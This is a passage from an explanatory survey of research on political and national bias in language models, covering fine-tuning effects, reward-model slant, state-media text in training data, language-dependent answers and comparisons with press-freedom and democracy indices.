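Training on preferences had less effect in most cases, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar positions. But one of the three methods Bhatia and colleagues tried raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

The people who write or choose the answers matter as well, and training can exaggerate their majority view. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They fine-tuned base models on reworded versions of some of these, varying the share of answers that matched the Democratic majority from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then computed

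agreement = (answers matching group 1) / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

On the questions covered in training, the models agreed with the larger side more often than that side's share of the data would suggest. The same happened when the groups differed by education or religion. If 70% of a developer's example answers reflect one party's view, the model may give that view well over 70% of the time. The models also favored the larger side, though less strongly, on questions the training had not covered. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

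Balanced data undid the tilt with one training method but not with another. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both sides. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the models close to where they had started when it used balanced data. That method needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to bring a strongly tilted model back to the middle.

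Much preference training also relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that people don't have to rate each one. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The raters' politics might explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, with the small amount of political material they found removed, and three sizes of model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher.

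These truth-trained reward models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but they favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the tilt. Differences in writing style explained the result for at most one set of facts. The base models may already have associated certain political positions with reliable sources, in which case training a reward model on neutral facts would bring out a slant from pretraining. The test statements are another possible source of error, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side's case better.

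Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also shift a model's views on other political subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check. An LLM judge then scored the model's views on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning answers lowered the average score by 0.186, and the left-leaning ones raised it by 0.168. A third set, written to be balanced, also moved the model somewhat to the right.

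Ordinary business data had a similar effect. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written like a consultant's advice, that tended to frame individual problems as structural moved the model 0.152 to the left. Sixty-two questions about business and finance moved it about 0.13 left or right, depending on the slant of the answers.

Graham and colleagues checked the scores with judges from three other providers, and the scores agreed closely. The effect was much weaker in the open model Gemma 3, at −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. Real fine-tuning sets often contain such a mixture, so the results without it may overstate the effect in practice.

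The side effects of fine-tuning don't always follow the political associations of the training data. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' answers to nine political questions changed a good deal, but in much the same way and toward neither party. For example, the original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both new versions often gave 0. Their explanations for the more extreme ratings were sometimes contradictory or nonsensical. The training may have taught them to state opinions they would previously have declined to give,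 or it may have made them less coherent.

Before training, developers can get a rough idea of which way fine-tuning will shift a model's answers. When Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, its answers usually moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's. But the movement was much smaller outside economics, and on some subjects the prompt barely changed the answers even though fine-tuning changed them a lot.

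## Why does the answer change with the language of the question?

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes mostly neutral texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance when asked in English, but most often writes supportive ones when asked in Chinese. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?* reported that the chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square and the Dalai Lama also depended on the language. The model and its developer are the same in both languages, so the developer's nationality can't explain the difference by itself.

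The most likely explanation is the training text. Locals and foreigners mostly write about a country in different languages, and a model tends to continue a Chinese sentence the way Chinese writers would.

Take Country X's law again. Suppose that 60 of 100 English texts call it weak, but only 10 of 50 texts in the local language do. If a model kept the two languages entirely apart, it would write "weak" 60% of the time in English and 20% of the time in the local language. If it pooled all 150 texts, it would write "weak" 47% of the time in both. Real models do some of each, which a simple formula can express:

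p("weak" in a language) = (1 − *s*) × (share in that language) + *s* × (share in all texts)

Here *s* is the degree of sharing between languages, from 0 to 1. With *s* at 0.5, the model writes "weak" 53% of the time in English and 33% in the local language. With *s* at 1, it writes "weak" 47% of the time in both, because the local texts have lowered the English figure from 60%. So a model that gives the same answer in every language may still have absorbed a slant from one of them.

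### State media in the training text

In some countries the government controls much of what local writers can publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, that test whether this control affects the answers of chatbots made elsewhere.

The researchers began with the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. They compared these with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both kinds of article "state-coordinated media". They scored each CulturaX document from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences it shared with these articles, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants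 read a sample of pairs just above that cutoff and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web before a crawler collected it.

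Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio is inflated because they identified the matches by copied text but the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1, which is still large. A match can also be a single reposted paragraph on a page with a lot of other text, so matches in 1.64% of documents don't mean that 1.64% of the words were copied.

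OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often, even though those phrases were more predictable. Their training data therefore probably included the state-coordinated text, but this test doesn't show whether that text changed the models' answers to political questions.

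### Adding state media to a model

For the third study, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy got scripted news from state-controlled media, and another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and from the same years. A third got random Chinese documents from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated ones removed. All the copies then had the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 political questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If it chose the copy's answer 50% of the time, that would mean no difference.

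After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news had a weaker effect, and random web text had the weakest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country."

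Random Chinese text also moved the answers in the government's favour, so part of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. The stricter comparison, with unscripted news, suggests that the scripts themselves add to the effect. The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the articles. The *s* in the formula above represents this partial sharing.

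The experiment shows that state-coordinated text can cause a slant, at least in a small model under favourable conditions that differ a good deal from commercial training. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so the scripted articles may have influenced it more than they would a model trained on much more. Models also tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last, and the scripted news came at the end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the recency problem and that they don't know how commercial models are trained, and they present the result as a plausible mechanism. They found a similar effect in Llama 3.1.

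### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from such text, their Chinese answers about China should be more favourable than their English ones. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language the question had been asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for the other questions.

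Language models acting as judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed this gap more consistently. Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

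These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. If every Chinese answer contained one extra compliment and was otherwise identical, a careful judge would rate it more favourable 100% of the time. A figure of 88% therefore means the difference is very consistent, but it could still be small.

The fifth study used questions that real people had typed, in case the researchers' own were unusual. It took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. Half of the Chinese-language political requests sampled from WildChat asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, while 30% sought information or opinions. Slant in such writing may reach more people than slant in a chat, since the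 user hands it in or publishes it.

### Thirty-seven countries

The last study, by Waight and colleagues, looked beyond China to 37 countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's own media therefore probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

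The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were more critical. The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It did not appear when the researchers used the same 37 languages to ask about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about everything.

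The researchers say this is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online in their languages. The two-language comparisons are stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers changed only the language, so the language or something that goes with it must have changed the answer. But these comparisons don't show which part of the training text was responsible. Only the Llama experiment directly varied the model's exposure to state media. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive and that each has other, possibly more benign, explanations. They argue that state influence on training text fits all six results best.

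They also concede that developers could remove the gap, for instance by having the software translate every question into English first. That would hide the influence without removing it, as setting *s* to 1 does in the example.

Most of the models in the paper are now obsolete, so the team repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held steady, and shows the same relation with press freedom across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model. Greater capability and two more years of post-training had evidently not removed this relation.

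### Language or developer?

A Chinese user may well be asking a Chinese model, in which case both the language and the model's origin influence the answer. Lim and Röttger separated the two by testing two American and two Chinese models in both English and Chinese. They drew 60 political issues from about 13,400 news articles, half of them from American coverage of China and half from Chinese coverage of the United States. They combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", in three framings and two languages, which gave 36,000 prompts per model. An LLM then rated each response on a scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue.

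The table gives the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones, in percentage points, for the issues taken from American coverage of China.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen 3 | China | −14.3 | +28.2 |

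Changing the language from English to Chinese raised the balance by 34 points on average. The Chinese models scored 17 points higher than the American ones, averaged over both languages, so on these issues language mattered about twice as much as the developer's country. The gap between the Chinese and American models was also wider in Chinese, at 24 points, than in English, at 9 points.

Across all 60 issues, the effects of language and the developer's country were closer in size. Lim and Röttger measured how far apart the models' ratings were, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of ratings are identical. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between developers' countries. Language mattered most on Xi's governance, China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. The developer's country mattered more on several American subjects, such as US influence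 in Latin America, US economic policy and the response to the 2023 Houthi attacks in the Red Sea. The models from the two countries also differed strongly on Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, with the Chinese ones more favourable or neutral.

The results on US-related issues need careful reading because the ratings measure support for an issue, not for a country. One of these issues is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that welcomes this counts as positive. That may be why GPT-4o-mini became more positive on US-related issues in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 became more negative. With only two models per country, the study also can't separate the effect of a developer's nationality from other differences between companies, and Lim and Röttger call their findings about developers descriptive only.

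The developer looks far more important in a different test. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, the judge rated DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China on 99% of prompts. Part of the contrast probably comes from the method, because choosing between two answers turns a small but consistent difference into a lopsided score.

Asking in Chinese does not always bring a model's answer closer to the official line. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which Qwen's Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages opinion about itself, while its English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. The test involved only one question, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's English answers are more candid.

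### Warmer toward authoritarians, or toward everyone?

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* by Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extends the comparison to the leaders of 197 countries. The researchers adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and put them to eight models in English and Mandarin. They converted the answers to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and classified the leaders as democratic or authoritarian by their type of regime.

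The study's main conclusion is that models favour democratic leaders clearly in English and less clearly in Mandarin. Averaged over the eight models, authoritarian leaders scored −0.07 in English and +0.10 in Mandarin. Democratic leaders' scores also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21, so more than half of the authoritarian leaders' gain seems to come from models rating leaders in general more favourably in Mandarin, and only the rest is specific to authoritarians. Every model still scored democratic leaders higher in both languages, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 the gap was slightly wider in Mandarin.

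The models also answered differently in Mandarin when the question wasn't about politics. The researchers asked them to name role models for 222 nationalities. On average, 36% of the political figures they named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. These authoritarians included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Some models seem to have interpreted "role model" as "famous leader", because the share of authoritarians fell, though not to zero, when the researchers added a definition that stressed helping others.

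Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest state-aligned text and translation effects as causes of the Mandarin results. The general rise in approval fits translation effects at least as well as state-aligned text. A phrase like "somewhat approve" may be milder in one language than in another, and a forced-choice test would record that difference in wording as a political one.

### Speakers' views or state influence?

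A more innocent explanation for much of this is that a model answering in Polish may just reflect what Polish speakers think, as a Polish encyclopedia might. The language of the question can change the answer even where no censor is involved. Mistral's chat model, for example, favoured France only when the prompt was in French.

Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, tested this idea on languages whose speakers are known to disagree. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete sentences such as "A woman who has an abortion is" in Swedish and Polish. Notes from Poland (2025), a news site, reports that GPT-3.5 was 23% more likely to give a liberal completion in Swedish than in Polish, and that the Polish completions more often contained words like "murderer". It cites a Pew survey in which 36% of Poles but only 4% of Swedes wanted abortion to be illegal, so the model's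 answers differed in the same direction as public opinion.

Walker and Timoneda also asked GPT-3.5 about Catalan independence in Catalan and in Spanish, and it produced negative texts about twice as often in Spanish. A difference in state control is unlikely to explain this, since most Catalan speakers live under the same national government as other Spaniards. The cause is probably a difference in opinion, because about half of Catalans support independence and most other Spaniards oppose it.

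Both gaps persisted in GPT-4, although it was more favourable to abortion than GPT-3.5 in both languages. Walker and Timoneda attribute that shift to OpenAI's filters. However, the two models also differed in training data and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filters.

Answers also change with the language on less heated subjects, such as the history of inventions. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% in other languages. They named the Chinese printer Bi Sheng in 98% of Chinese answers and 79% of others, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont in 81% of Portuguese answers and 66% of others. The rates for figures already famous in English hardly changed, because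 the models named them almost every time in any language.

Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds that the answer named that person by 1.8. A claimant otherwise named half the time would be named about 64% of the time. The models usually described the credit as disputed, and only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact. But a user who asks in one language doesn't learn that asking in another would have produced other names.

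The study contains evidence for both readings. The effect was larger for people whose countries commemorate them with holidays, stamps or statues, and Popov's fame owes much to a Soviet campaign. Yet Jost Bürgi, a co-inventor of logarithms for whom the researchers found no official commemoration, still gained 9 points in German. A name can appear more often in its own language without a government promoting it. Guey and colleagues also note that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian user well.

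The 37-country study offers one way to tell the two readings apart. If models only absorbed national pride, answers should be more flattering in the local language in free countries too, but they were not. This is evidence against national pride as the explanation, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that models reflect what people write. Citizens of free countries criticise their governments more openly, so a model that copied ordinary people's posts might show the same pattern.

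Researchers could also compare a model's answers with anonymous surveys. If its answers in Chinese praised the government more than Chinese speakers themselves do, the extra praise would have to come from something other than their opinions. However, people who fear the authorities may not answer surveys honestly. Another approach is to compare communities that share a language but not a government. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach, giving ChatGPT the same prompts in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. It treats differences in the answers, for example in descriptions of the Uyghurs, as a sign of censorship. But people in Taiwan and on the mainland also disagree about politics, so the differences could reflect their opinions instead.

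The most convincing test would be to train two large models from scratch, identical except that one never saw the state-coordinated documents. Any part of the gap between languages that disappeared in that model would be due to those documents. Waight and colleagues considered training many models on different mixtures of text too expensive, so they retrained a small one. Even this test would miss the effects of text that censors deleted before anyone could collect it, and of opinions that citizens formed by reading state media and then repeated in their own words.

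Uneven post-training is a third possibility. Walker and Timoneda note that OpenAI concentrated its filtering on English. If a developer teaches a model to be even-handed mainly through English examples, its answers in Polish or Chinese may stay closer to what it learned in pretraining. The language gap would then depend on both the training text and how well the developer's corrections carry over to other languages. Refusals, which vary with the country in question, complicate this further.

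### Deliberate attempts to influence models

All of this can happen without a government intending to influence chatbots. Margaret Roberts, one of the *Nature* researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the results are not evidence that governments control their media for this purpose, or that AI companies set out to please them. Osmonbekov (2026), discussing the same research in *Fortune* (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*), also notes that it does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. In their Good Authority article, the researchers say they expect governments to try to influence chatbots in future, if they are not trying already.

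Chatbots that search the web can also pass on state text that was not in their training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. It found that the chatbots were more likely to repeat the false claims in Mandarin, and attributed the difference to the sources and systems they rely on in each language.

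Governments may gain influence over training text without doing anything new. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge for theirs or, like the *New York Times*, sue to keep AI companies from using them.

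## How do models judge countries' governments and institutions?

Researchers can test whether a model judges Country X too harshly by giving it the questionnaire that human experts fill in and comparing the answers. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the models 54 questions about 171 countries from V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions around the world. Four of the questions are close to the claim "Country X's courts are weak", since they ask how independent the high court and the lower courts are and whether the government complies with their rulings.

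The models declined only 50 of about 18,500 requests. GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts for about 80% of countries, by 0.28 points on average, on scales such as 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Llama gave higher ratings than the experts for 97% of countries, by 0.5 points on average. GPT-4o would therefore probably describe the same court as weaker than Llama would. However, these averages pool all 54 questions, so courts could be an exception.

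Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed. The gaps were larger where the experts disagreed more and the expert rating was therefore less certain. This disagreement tends to be greatest for poorer and less democratic countries. V-Dem's experts, for example, hardly differ over Switzerland or Denmark but differ a lot over Rwanda and Libya.

Averaging the two models reduced the overall gap to about 0.1, and Weidmann and colleagues suggest combining models for this reason. But the improvement comes mostly from the two gaps having opposite signs, since −0.28 and +0.5 average to +0.11. Averaging two pessimistic models would not cancel their errors in this way.

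Some of the agreement may come from recalling earlier ratings. V-Dem published the 2023 ratings after both models' training data ended, but institutions change slowly, so a model trained on the 2022 ratings could get many of the 2023 ones right. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats the test with newer models such as GPT-6 Luna, warns that high agreement may partly reflect recall of published scores. But recall can't explain why one model's ratings were too negative and the other's too positive.

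### Press freedom in 180 countries

The largest comparison of this kind is *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, by Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025). It uses the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders publishes every year. In early 2025 the researchers asked six models its 117 questions about each of 180 countries. One question asks whether the country's process for licensing broadcasters is transparent, with five answers from "Yes, completely" to "No, not at all". The best answer earns 100 points, the worst earns 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

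All six models rated most countries as less free than the index does. The abstract gives the range as 71% to 93% of countries, but the results report 97% for ChatGPT and 96% for Gemini.

The gaps also followed a pattern. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line:

model's score − index score = *a* + *b* × (index score)

With all six models pooled, *b* was −0.25, so the shortfall grew by 2.5 points for every extra 10 points of press freedom, which is the paradox the title refers to. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each model's line to two imaginary countries, an unfree one that scores 25 on the index and a free one that scores 85.

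| Model | Developer's country | Countries rated below the index | Average gap | Gap for the unfree country | Gap for the free country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 97% | −16.8 | −10.8 | −22.3 |
| Gemini | United States | 96% | −16.8 | −6.5 | −26.3 |
| Qwen | China | 93% | −16.0 | −4.7 | −26.2 |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 89% | −16.6 | +4.3 | −36.2 |
| Mistral | France | 87% | −11.9 | −1.8 | −21.0 |
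| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.6 | 0.0 | −10.6 |

Falcon shrinks the gap the most. It would score the free country at about 49 and the unfree one at about 29, a difference of 20 points compared with 60 on the index.

Loaiza and colleagues also report home bias in five of the six models, meaning that a model rates its own country higher than its treatment of other countries would predict, even if that rating is below the index. They put the bonus at 8.1 points for ChatGPT and 9.5 for Gemini (both for the United States), 9.2 for Qwen and 11.5 for DeepSeek (both for China), and 1.9 for Falcon. DeepSeek rated China almost 20 points above the index. Mistral is the exception, but the paper reports its result inconsistently. The main text gives France a bonus of 2.3 points, while a figure and the appendix show a penalty.

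The appendix also gives quite different home biases for the other models, such as 26.5 points for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Falcon. This is probably because the appendix compares the home country with the model's average gap, while the main text also adjusts for the models' leniency toward unfree countries. Going by its line, Falcon would rate any country with an index score of 30 about 17 points more leniently than its average, so most of its apparent favour for the Emirates is favour it shows to every country with so little press freedom. Only the American and Chinese models then have a sizeable home bias. Nationality may not fully explain even that, because the Chinese model Qwen also favoured the United States in a smaller run with the answer options shuffled.

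### Why would free countries lose the most points?

Loaiza and colleagues think the cause is the amount of published criticism, which is greater in a country with a free press than in one where editors are afraid to criticize the government. They add that bad news spreads further than good news, so complaints are overrepresented in the training text.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and some evidence is against it. Llama 3.1 presumably learned from the same critical web text as other models, yet it overrated nearly every country in the V-Dem test, in which six of the 54 questions are about the media. The explanation fits better with the finding that models rate unfree governments more favorably in the national language than in English. But that finding does little to explain why English answers would be lenient, since foreign correspondents can report what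 local editors leave out.

Hedging could produce the same pattern. Even if a model can identify the right answer, it might always choose the one a step closer to the middle, such as "Yes, somewhat" when the truth is "Yes, completely" and "Not very" when the truth is "No, not at all". On a five-answer question, a free country then loses 25 points and an unfree one gains 25. If the model also rates every country too low, free countries lose a lot and unfree ones lose little or even gain. Falcon's figures are consistent with rating every country 16 points too low and hedging by 20 points, since −16 − 20 = −36 and −16 + 20 = +4. Any straight line can be split up like this, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that Falcon hedged, but it does show that the pattern can arise without any difference in what journalists publish.

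Plain mistakes have a similar effect, because a wrong answer can hardly raise the score of a country near the top of the scale or lower the score of one near the bottom.

If the problem is hedging, better-worded answer options might fix it. V-Dem's options describe each level, for example "All major media outlets criticize the government at least occasionally", which leaves less room for a cautious "somewhat". That may be why GPT-4o matched V-Dem's experts so well on wealthy democracies, where ChatGPT did worst in the press study. To test the other explanation directly, researchers could train a small model further on one free country's critical reporting, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media, and see whether the model then rates that country lower.

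### Are expert indices a fair yardstick?

If a model rates a country lower than an expert index does, the model may be wrong, the experts may be wrong, or the two may use the scale differently.

The World Press Freedom Index is based mostly on judgment. According to Loaiza and colleagues, a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets makes up only a fifteenth of each country's score. The rest comes from a questionnaire answered by journalists, academics and human rights defenders. A Danish editor and an Egyptian editor may interpret "somewhat transparent" differently. Reporters Without Borders also does not publish scores for individual questions, so outsiders cannot see on which questions a model's answers differ from the experts'.

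The researchers tried to validate the index by comparing it with the share of people in each country who trust the news. The two rose together, but the index accounted for only 9% to 14% of the variation in trust, even after the researchers removed outliers such as Kenya and Nigeria, where trust is high and press freedom is low. This weak match is only weak evidence against the index, because people can trust a press that isn't free.

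V-Dem has about six experts rate each item and, as *JEV versus LLMs* explains, corrects statistically for differences in how they use the scale. This correction can't remove an error that all the experts share. Weidmann and colleagues summarise a dispute among political scientists about whether there is such an error. Little and Meng, and separately Treisman, argued in 2024 that psychological biases may have made experts too pessimistic about the recent state of democracy, since more factual indicators do not show the same decline. Knutsen and other researchers rejected the criticism. If the critics are right, a pessimistic model such as GPT-4o is further from the truth than its gap from V-Dem's ratings suggests, and an optimistic one such as Llama is closer.

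There seem to be no published tests that compare what models say about a country's law with a rule-of-law or corruption index, though such an index would be the natural yardstick. The World Justice Project (2025) bases its Rule of Law Index on the experiences of more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars, in 143 countries and jurisdictions. The index covers areas including absence of corruption, regulatory enforcement, and civil and criminal justice. The Worldwide Governance Indicators, another common source, measure perceptions. As *Does Better Governance Guarantee Less Corruption?* (2019) notes, their "control of corruption" indicator measures how far people think officials use public power for private gain. That score could stay the same for years after a country passes an excellent anti-corruption act.

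These indices largely agree. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025), a study of Venezuela, combined nine indicators of judicial independence and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 with three other measures of courts and the rule of law. Squaring those correlations shows that the measures share between two thirds and three quarters of their variation. That is enough to tell the best legal systems from the worst, but two indices can still give quite different ratings to a country in the middle. The indices may also agree because the experts behind them read the same reports.

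Even with a perfect index, a gap would not always mean national bias. Suppose the index gives Country X 60 and Country Y 40, and a model gives them 43 and 23. The model is 17 points too harsh on both, but it treats them alike. If it gives Country Z 20 when the index gives 50, then Z loses 30 points, 13 more than the others, and only those 13 suggest a bias against Z in particular:

country-specific gap = (model's score − index score) − (model's average gap)

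Comparing two models' ratings of the same country cancels out any error in the index, because the error affects both models' gaps from the index equally. The evidence that DeepSeek rates China unusually high is therefore stronger than the evidence that models in general underrate press freedom. The index could score nearly every country too high, but that would not explain why DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rates China so much higher than Gemini does.

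### Twenty million forced choices

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, looked at what ChatGPT's preferences have in common, without comparing them to an external benchmark. They asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions, such as which of two countries is safer, and instructed it to name one and add nothing else. The questions covered 311 topics and compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. Comparing every pair of 197 countries and territories in both orders took 38,612 questions per topic. A country gained a point from a pair if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise scored nothing.

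About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These outcomes were most common for insulting questions, such as which country has uglier or stupider people, and least common for questions about society as a whole, including corruption, safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human feedback in post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging societies.

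The rankings generally favoured rich countries. When asked which country has smarter people, the model placed every high-income country in the top group and most of Africa in the lowest. The researchers attribute this to the model repeating common word pairings and having the most information about places with plenty of English text. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) likewise says that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank favourably. This seems to conflict with the idea that models rate free countries lower because those countries publish so much about their own failings, since they are mostly the same well-documented places. Both could be true if the extra criticism lowers a rich country's absolute score without changing its rank.

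Like other pairwise comparisons, these scores show how consistently a country wins but not by how much. Rich countries tend to do well in corruption indices, so a ranking that puts them on top may match expert opinion, but the ranking of intelligence can't be defended this way.

### Do models take their own country's side?

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek to rate six leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek was the only model to rate Xi Jinping positively overall, and it rated China and Russia higher than the three Western models did. But it still rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of the places it rated.

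The Western models showed little sign of favoring their own countries' leaders or their owners' views. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok was very positive about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, although Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, was publicly critical of him at the time.

The researchers then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to view a leader and asked whether they agreed with false claims, for example that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The higher the assigned favourability, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. Agreement with hostile falsehoods changed less, particularly in GPT-4o. Because the prompt supplied the attitude, this shows that the models play an assigned role consistently, not that DeepSeek's own favourable view of Xi leads it to agree with flattering falsehoods about him.

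In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 disputed historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War. They wrote two accounts of every event, one from each side. The models had to choose one account or say that both were right or both were wrong. The prompt did not label the accounts by country.

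| Model | Developer's country | US account | Chinese account | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

The table covers the 14 disputes between the United States and China. GigaChat also preferred the American account to the Soviet one in 64% of answers. This is hard to explain by home bias, though a Russian developer in 2025 may not share the Soviet view. The two American models differ from each other far more than Llama differs from Qwen.

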